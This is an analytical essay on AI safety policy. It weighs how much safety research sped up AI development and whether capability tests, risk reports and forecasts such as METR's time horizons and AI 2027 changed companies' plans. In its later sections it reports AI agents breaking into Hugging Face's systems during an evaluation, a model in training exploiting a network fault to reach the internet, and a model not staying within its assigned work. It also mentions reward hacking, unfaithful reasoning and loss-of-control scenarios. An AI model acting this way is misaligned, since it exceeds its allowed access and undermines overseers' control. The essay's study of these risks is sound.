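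Their main precedent is automated software testing. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find security flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who never used AI.

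Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience so far. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Resilience also depends on information, because a hospital cannot prepare for a new kind of attack that nobody has told it about. The sceptics agree with Christiano on this point. They want developers to disclose more about their systems, and they see little use in keeping dangerous techniques secret once those techniques are widespread.

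Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. Governments can monitor the materials and equipment an attacker needs to make a virus, but an AI system that evades its own developer might not need any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and expect humans to remain in control through ordinary means. If they are wrong, the measures they recommend would cover only part of the danger. The few months they dismiss could also matter a great deal if AI had begun to automate its own research.

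Their doubts about forecasting also apply to their own 2024 claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk should be equally unsure whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

### Planning for several pathways

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating advanced AI the same way. Planners would choose several plausible pathways with serious consequences, prepare for each, and watch for early signs of which is happening. They would have to reconsider any plan that assumed slow progress if AI systems could complete weeks-long software projects or had largely automated more than half of AI research. *Radical Optionality* similarly favours building government capacity that would be useful in many scenarios, given a real possibility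 of transformative AI within ten years.

Governments would respond to different signs in different areas. They would tighten security once any model, even an unreleased one, showed a dangerous ability, but could wait for evidence of job losses before expanding retraining. They would still have to set up the retraining system in advance, because the necessary laws and budgets take years.

Planning for several pathways answers much of the sceptics' case. A government can hire technical experts and require accident reports without knowing whether general AI will arrive in 2033 or 2050, and Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures. But planners still need a rough idea of probability to decide which pathways are plausible. Without one, they would have no grounds for ruling out even an alien invasion. A rough idea is enough to justify inexpensive measures that are useful anyway, but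 it is much harder to use it to justify a ban on training large models, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. Narayanan and Kapoor were objecting to policies of that kind, and their objection still applies.

The approach also depends on noticing the signs in time. METR said in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure models able to complete tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. The tests would therefore be unreliable for projects that take weeks, one of the signs Sarma and colleagues suggest. The best evidence of automated AI research is in companies' internal records, most of which outsiders cannot see.

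Governments may not act even when a sign is clear. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached near-perfect scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single result has changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against thresholds that automatically trigger a response. They also accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late if AI advanced as quickly as some company leaders expect.

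For a government that plans this way, measurements and descriptions of how AI might develop are more useful than a precise arrival date. The measurements are safer to publish than the descriptions.

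## How much safety researchers' ideas have sped up AI development

The main drawback of sharing safety research is that it may help people build advanced AI sooner. Tamsin Leake thought this harm usually outweighed the benefit, but she did not put a number on it. Conjecture, an AI company in London, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that safety researchers need overwhelming reasons before they advance capabilities on purpose. Paul Christiano thought this argument needed numbers, and he gave a numerical estimate of the harm in his reply.

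### Christiano's estimate

Let $A$ be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Let $B$ be how much each one speeds up capabilities, compared with what the same person would do as a capability researcher. Christiano guessed that $A$ was 1 percent, or 10 percent on a broad definition of safety work, and that $B$ was about 10 percent. Safety researchers would then be responsible for

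$$A \times B = 0.1\% \text{ to } 1\%$$

of progress in capabilities. To compare this harm with the good that safety research does, he multiplied it by $C$, the number of months of faster safety research needed to make up for one month of faster capability research. He guessed that $C$ was 10, so the harm came to between 1 and 10 percent of the benefit.

He thought the true figure was closer to 1 percent. He estimated that capability research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings advanced AI nearer, with other causes including better chips, experience with products and the training of new staff. Avoiding the harm would also hold back safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30 percent of their possible topics, he expected the loss to be at least two to four times as bad as a 30 percent cut in their output, partly because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

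According to Christiano, other people in the field mostly disagreed with him about $B$. Many seemed to put it near 100 percent, and near 1,000 percent for good alignment work. With $C$ still at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit would be:

| Value of $B$ | $A$ = 1% | $A$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Head counts suggest that even his lower value of $A$ was too high. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there were about 300 capability researchers for every AGI safety researcher, which makes $A$ about 0.3 percent. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from a careers advice organisation, estimates that between 76 and 536 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2022. But most of the world's AI researchers have nothing to do with the most advanced models. At OpenAI,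 about 7 of 400 employees, or nearly 2 percent, were on the alignment team, and their ideas could much more easily reach the people building those models.

The larger problem is that $B$ is an average. Suppose that the average capability researcher contributes one unit of progress and that there are 1,000 safety researchers. If each safety researcher contributes 0.1 units by accident, $B$ is 10 percent. If one instead discovers something worth 1,000 units, $B$ rises to about 110 percent, although the other 999 contribute no more than before. The capability researchers' average already includes their breakthroughs, but with so few safety researchers, a single discovery can account for most of $B$.

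Christiano's estimate of his own influence suggests that a few safety researchers account for most of the group's effect on AI progress. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. That is more than the 0.1 percent that his lower values give for all safety researchers together. The comparison is inexact, since some of his work was on training early language models rather than on safety.

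Most safety researchers may be able to worry less about the harm from sharing their ideas. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts Christiano's model to a single paper and advises researchers to think carefully before sharing their work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm they could do, and that this anxiety drives some of them out of the field. The post's writer, who had been too new to judge how dangerous an idea was, later agreed.

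### Whether a small advance grows

Another reason Conjecture expected a larger effect was that progress in AI compounds, so it thought a small advance today could bring dangerous systems much closer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that exponential growth does not imply this. He argued that an advance shortens the time to dangerous AI by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

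Suppose that capabilities double every year and that a discovery improves them by 5 percent. Developers reach every later level sooner by

$$\frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 2} \approx 0.07 \text{ years},$$

or about 26 days. The gap in capability between the two histories keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at 26 days. The same is true of faster kinds of growth, as long as the rate of progress depends only on the level already reached, because the discovery just moves the field further along the same curve. If progress also depends on something with its own timetable, such as the construction of chip factories, some of the 26 days may disappear.

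Conjecture's argument is stronger when applied to investment. A discovery that leads investors to spend more can raise the growth rate itself, and the time saved may then increase. The effect on investment therefore matters at least as much as the technical gain in each case below.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who think safety research has sped up AI usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. For each judgement, a person watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Christiano wanted to get a basic method working so that safety researchers could study how it failed and build on it. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to thought it was impractical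 to train AI on expensive human judgements.

OpenAI itself made the most important use of the method. A team there began applying it to language models in 2018, and some of its members later adapted it for products. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Other companies used RLHF too. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, released in July 2023.

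Withholding the 2017 paper would probably not have prevented ChatGPT, because OpenAI already had the method and the people who had developed it. Secrecy might have slowed OpenAI's competitors. To keep the method out of products altogether, Christiano would have had to do the research at an organization that wasn't building the models.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He expected that OpenAI could have been nearly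 as successful by training the model to imitate good conversations.

Two comparisons bear on how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen tests in which the successor was only modestly better, but commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, such as the data. The second comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that it was too badly behaved to sell. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Because Habryka was relying on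 an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, it is weak evidence for either side.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they expressed their views as lengths of time. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion increased it by 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most investment and that a race between Google and Microsoft might speed up development further. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought AGI four to eight weeks closer.

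That is a short time, but much longer than Christiano's model implies. About five and a half years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and 1 percent of that is 20 days. By Habryka's figures, one method sped up AI development by more than the model's higher estimate for all safety research.

These figures also depend on whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was sure that someone would have. Researchers had been training simple systems from human ratings since at least 2008, and he thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and that the only other company he knew of with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind had also described a chatbot trained with RLHF in September 2022, but that work wasn't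 independent of the original project either, because DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper and the chatbot's developers included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

One critic said that Christiano's work on RLHF had done no good if other people would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters a great deal in science and engineering generally. His reply also applies to the harm, since developing a method two years earlier gives companies two more years to sell it as well as giving safety researchers more time to study it.

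### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano thought that people worried about safety had sped up AI much more through GPT-3 than through RLHF. In January 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei published its work on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its developers add data, parameters and computing power. When developers use computing power $C$ efficiently, the model's prediction error $L$ falls roughly as

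$$L \propto C^{-0.05},$$

so ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude. In May, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it.

Other companies soon built similar models. Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced models slightly larger than GPT-3 between April and August 2021. Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a model three times as large as GPT-3 in October, and DeepMind described its own in December. Habryka thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected investment more than the release of ChatGPT had.

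Several of the two papers' authors cared about safety and later founded Anthropic, but their work on the papers was not safety research that happened to help capabilities. Christiano described the training of GPT-3 as a deliberate attempt at a big advance by people who cared about safety. He thought AI researchers had persistently overrated clever ideas and underrated spending on larger models. GPT-3 led them to correct that mistake sooner than they might have otherwise.

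Someone else would probably have corrected it eventually. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar scaling curves in 2017, and Google had invented the Transformer and had plenty of chips. But Google did not train a model like GPT-3 first, and Baidu's curves did not set off a rush to build larger models. Seeing a large model work seems to have convinced other companies. Conjecture thought that without GPT-2 and GPT-3 the field might have taken a different route altogether, perhaps by combining many small systems. If so, OpenAI changed what kind of AI companies build as well as when it arrived.

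Scaling laws are an exception to the general rule that measurements help developers less than technical ideas do, because they predict how good a larger model will be. A company can use a scaling law to forecast what it will get if it spends ten times as much, while a test of whether a model can break into a server only measures how good the company's current product is.

### Chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a test of whether keeping ideas private slows AI progress. According to Conjecture, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, knew about the technique for years before it spread widely. Conjecture thought this delay had drastically slowed AI progress.

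Christiano disagreed, saying that several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. He said the technique failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. Results in Google's 2022 paper on chain of thought support this explanation. The technique did little for models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, but it raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model, from 18 percent to 57 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. If the technique had been publicized earlier, most developers who heard about it would have lacked a model good enough to benefit.

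Christiano judged less accurately how much the technique would matter. In 2023, he asked what significant improvement anyone had gotten from training models to use chain of thought, noting that ChatGPT did not depend on it. OpenAI achieved such an improvement in September 2024 with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other leading companies soon released similar models.

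Safety researchers had little to do with the technique's spread. Christiano had described something similar in 2016, as part of a plan for building trustworthy AI out of simple steps, but no language model could have used it then. It was made widely known by capability researchers at Google, who had the idea and a model large enough to show that it worked.

### Interpretability and new architectures

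Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, might also show engineers how to build a better one. The clearest example so far is a design called H3. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that Transformers learn from their prompts mainly through "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of a piece of text and copy what came after it. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to design H3, which improved on earlier state space models. These models are an alternative to Transformers, and their computing needs grow more slowly as the text gets longer.

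They tested existing state space models on two small tasks. In one, the model has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it sees pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. The existing models did badly at the first task and imperfectly at the second, so the researchers designed H3 to remember earlier symbols and compare them. They then trained several designs on ordinary text and measured their perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word:

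| Design | Correct on the marker task | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 almost caught up with the Transformer, and Fu and colleagues credit the tasks with showing them what was missing. This is a documented case of capability researchers using a safety team's published result within months. But the last two rows suggest that the result helped less than it first appears. Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares words with each other. When the researchers added two attention layers, the older design did nearly as well as H3, even though it had failed the marker task on its own. Engineers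 who didn't know about induction heads could have gotten most of the improvement by mixing the two kinds of layer.

They might also have found the tasks elsewhere, since DeepMind researchers had used a version of the second one in 2014. Much of H3's speedup came from a faster way of running the calculations on existing chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability. H3 influenced later work, including Mamba, a 2023 state space model that AI21 Labs combined with attention layers in a commercial model. But one safety researcher said in early 2023 that he could not name any leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. H3 shows that interpretability research can help AI development, but not that it has sped it up noticeably.

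### Warnings that drew people into AI

A warning about advanced AI can persuade a reader that such AI is possible and that the reader should be the one to build it, even though the warning contains no technical method. The histories of three leading companies contain evidence of this.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Three months later, he suggested to Elon Musk in an email that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.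 They announced OpenAI in December. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which was to put more emphasis on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman gave no evidence for the ranking, and he was talking about a prominent critic of his company. But he co-founded OpenAI, so his account of why it was started deserves some weight.

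Google bought DeepMind in 2014, fear of Google helped to create OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to Anthropic. If DeepMind had not found a backer in 2010, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might all have looked very different. It is much harder to say how much later advanced AI would have arrived in that case. The University of Toronto group whose image recognition system started the deep learning boom in 2012 had no connection with these warnings, and neither did the Google researchers who invented the Transformer. A world without DeepMind or OpenAI would still have had neural networks, better chips and several very rich technology companies.

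Anyone who blames the warnings for these companies should also credit the warnings with creating most of the field of AI safety, including the companies' own safety teams. In 2023, one person who replied to Conjecture's post considered OpenAI probably harmful on balance, but thought Anthropic could more easily do more good than harm, because it had sped AI up less and had a better claim to be careful. Anthropic was much smaller then. In 2026 it is one of the leading developers, so its effect on speed must have grown.

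### From forecasting AI to automating work

A smaller case involves researchers from Epoch AI, a group that publishes data and forecasts on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems. In April 2025, its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced a company called Mechanize, which aimed eventually to automate all work. It would start by building simulated workplaces in which AI developers could train and test their agents.

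Habryka said this came close to confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, respected the founders' research but thought automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people. Epoch had already faced criticism over FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

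Mechanize's founders replied that automation would produce enormous wealth and that people could live on dividends, government support and other non-wage income. They later argued in an essay that technology follows a largely fixed path, so people can choose whether to hasten full automation but not whether it happens. This defence resembles Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF, but Christiano was explaining why an accidental effect was small, while Mechanize was speeding up automation on purpose because its founders thought sooner was better.

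The case is little evidence on whether Epoch should have published its data. Nobody has shown that an Epoch chart taught a developer how to build anything. Mechanize gained three people from Epoch who had detailed knowledge of the field, good reputations and useful contacts. They would have had these even if Epoch had shown its forecasts only to governments. A safety organisation could reduce the risk of losing staff to such a company by asking job candidates whether they want AI to go faster, which would have fewer drawbacks than secrecy.

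### Which kind of sharing has cost the most

The best-documented speedups came from working methods, especially those that their developers had shown to work on a large model. Companies named GPT-3 as the model they were trying to match, and they matched it within about 18 months. RLHF began as a safety project and was later used in the best-known AI product in the world. People who disagree about how much it sped up AI development are arguing over days or weeks. The H3 researchers cited the interpretability finding they had used, but that finding's effect on leading models is too small to detect.

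Safety researchers' warnings may have sped up AI development by more than a few weeks, because they may have contributed to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Founders have said that warnings influenced them. But how much the warnings mattered depends on what Thiel, Altman and Musk would have done without them, which is a matter of guesswork. This effect is also hard to avoid, because a researcher who tells the public that advanced AI could be catastrophic has to say that it could be extremely powerful.

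There is much less evidence that publishing ordinary measurements has sped up AI development. ARC Evals' description of its tests inspired Auto-GPT, but someone would probably have built it soon anyway. Scaling laws are unusual among measurements because companies can use them to decide what to buy. The evidence is weakest for forecasts, although this may be partly because investors who read them rarely say so. These cases therefore give safety researchers more reason to hesitate before publishing a training method that works than before publishing a test result or a predicted date.

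## Whether better understanding has changed safety planning

Publishing test results has probably sped up AI development very little, but even a small speedup needs a benefit to justify it. In 2023, Paul Christiano expected the benefit to be better decisions by companies and governments, but he had few such decisions to point to. There are now enough to check whether information about AI prompted them, and whether people would have decided differently without it.

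### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

In December 2023, OpenAI published rules for what it would do as its models became more dangerous. The current version, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until safeguards make the risk small enough. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

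A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from experts' assessments and a few days of tests on Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

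Astra later scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

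The effect of these tests is hard to separate from that of an accident. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the accident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. But *Path to Astra* links the best-known measure, a two-week pause in some training, to the accident.

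The company attributed other measures to the tests. It already required monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools. After 7 August, it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run a model. The company applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and much of that work was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

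The tests therefore changed what OpenAI did, though not by much. On 3 September, it began offering Astra to a few organisations, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it promised the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. The company had run the tests and judged its own safeguards, and it stood to earn money from the release.

Tests may have made a bigger difference to the next model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned work. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release and later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back. By late November, it had released a successor, Astra 6.2.

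These decisions are better evidence that measuring capabilities is useful than that publishing the measurements is. OpenAI ran the tests itself and could have acted on the results without telling anyone. Publishing the framework may still have helped, because it let outsiders compare OpenAI's decisions with its earlier promises.

Another accident caused a broader stoppage than the Astra tests did. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network's settings to gain limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains its leading models without live internet access. Accidents seem to have mattered at OpenAI at least as much as the test evidence that Christiano wanted to share.

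### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic had similar rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

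Anthropic knew far more about its models' abilities in 2026 than when it published the policy in 2023, but it still weakened the commitment. A company may learn that its model is dangerous and still decide that pausing would only let a rival build the same thing. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, since better information can make the danger clearer without giving any company a reason to stop alone.

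The new policy did create a way to use information. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

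Such a small difference can matter when a policy contains a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI had tightened its rules as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that waits until it is confident that a model has crossed a threshold might do nothing in response to the same evidence. Companies should therefore decide in advance how to treat uncertain results.

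By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had crossed another threshold in its policy, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If those measures are substantial, they will be better evidence that outside assessment changes plans.

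### METR's time horizon

Many people judge how quickly AI is advancing by METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in minutes, or it may take longer than they do.

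METR first times people with relevant expertise as they do a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $b$ is a positive number that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

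*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that $b$ is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours. A manager who can check every answer may care about the 50 percent horizon, but one who wants to leave the model alone needs a success rate well above 80 percent.

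Forecasters rely heavily on METR's measure. In 2025, the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and a Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which is written for governments. METR's tests have therefore reached people who make plans, but this does not show that those people changed their plans.

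The measure became unreliable just as its results became most important. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but its set contained few very long ones. If the set had five tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points and could move the estimated horizon a great deal. In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In June, it warned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

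METR updated the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set is much longer, and the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months.

METR also gave models tasks that are harder to grade. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government that looked only at the time horizon might expect AI to replace researchers sooner than one that also looked at these results.

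### AI 2027

The most widely read account of how advanced AI might arrive is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research. Its AI systems become superhuman programmers in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of the year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival and humanity loses control. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can oversee.

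The writers combined forecasts of computing power, programming ability and research speed with their own judgement. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies.

For programming ability, they extrapolated METR's time horizon and expected its growth to speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then take

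$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}.$$

If each doubling took only 5 percent less time than the one before, the total would be 80 months. A small change in an assumption that nobody can check over a long period can therefore delay the end of the scenario by more than three years.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario and worried about the kind of risks it describes. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. He did not describe any decision that the scenario had changed.

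In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. One reader in the discussion of *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the curve, because no model seemed likely to improve that much in time. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the scenario's forecast for that measure was only a few months too early.

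Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a milestone predicted for 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

Figures from inside AI companies are much less favourable to the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's models could do tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's could do tasks of nine minutes. The original scenario had AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, which overstates the task length by a factor of more than 100.

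Some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It asks how long a skilled programmer would take, but someone who already knows a particular system may be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* had acknowledged that this could happen. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because it also includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

With a doubling every four months, a 100-fold gap takes a little over two years to close. But according to the analysis, the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario implied. A planner who took the scenario's dates literally would have expected AI to work alone for far longer than it could.

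*AI 2027* may have been too cautious about research speed. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of the scenario. People at Anthropic were using AI mostly as an assistant, so it could speed up their research without completing month-long tasks alone. The scenario predicted the direction of change in both research speed and AI's ability to work alone, but readers could not rely on it for the relative timing of the two.

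Some people worried that *AI 2027* would help bring about what it described. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued soon after its publication that it made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and hid the points at which people could act. An official who expects China to build superintelligence by 2027 might also decide that the United States has to build it first. The writers had included an ending in which people slow down, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Vance's answer shows how a reader can take the danger seriously and still see the race as a reason not to pause, though he could easily have held that view without reading *AI 2027*.

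### Two forecasts from 2023

People can also plan around how they expect advanced AI to be developed, without relying on a predicted date. In 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how developers would turn language models into capable agents, and their forecasts favoured different safety research.

Christiano expected agents to keep working in steps that people could read. He thought end-to-end training, which rewards the final result of a whole task, would make at most a marginal difference to their performance. He also expected little serious reward hacking until AI was about as useful as a human worker. Habryka thought developers would get capable agents fastest through end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments. He expected the agents' written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how they reached their answers.

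Habryka has been closer to the truth about training, as o1 and later reasoning models showed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, says that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently, and attributes much of the recent rise to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of computing budgets. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still implies tenfold growth a year.

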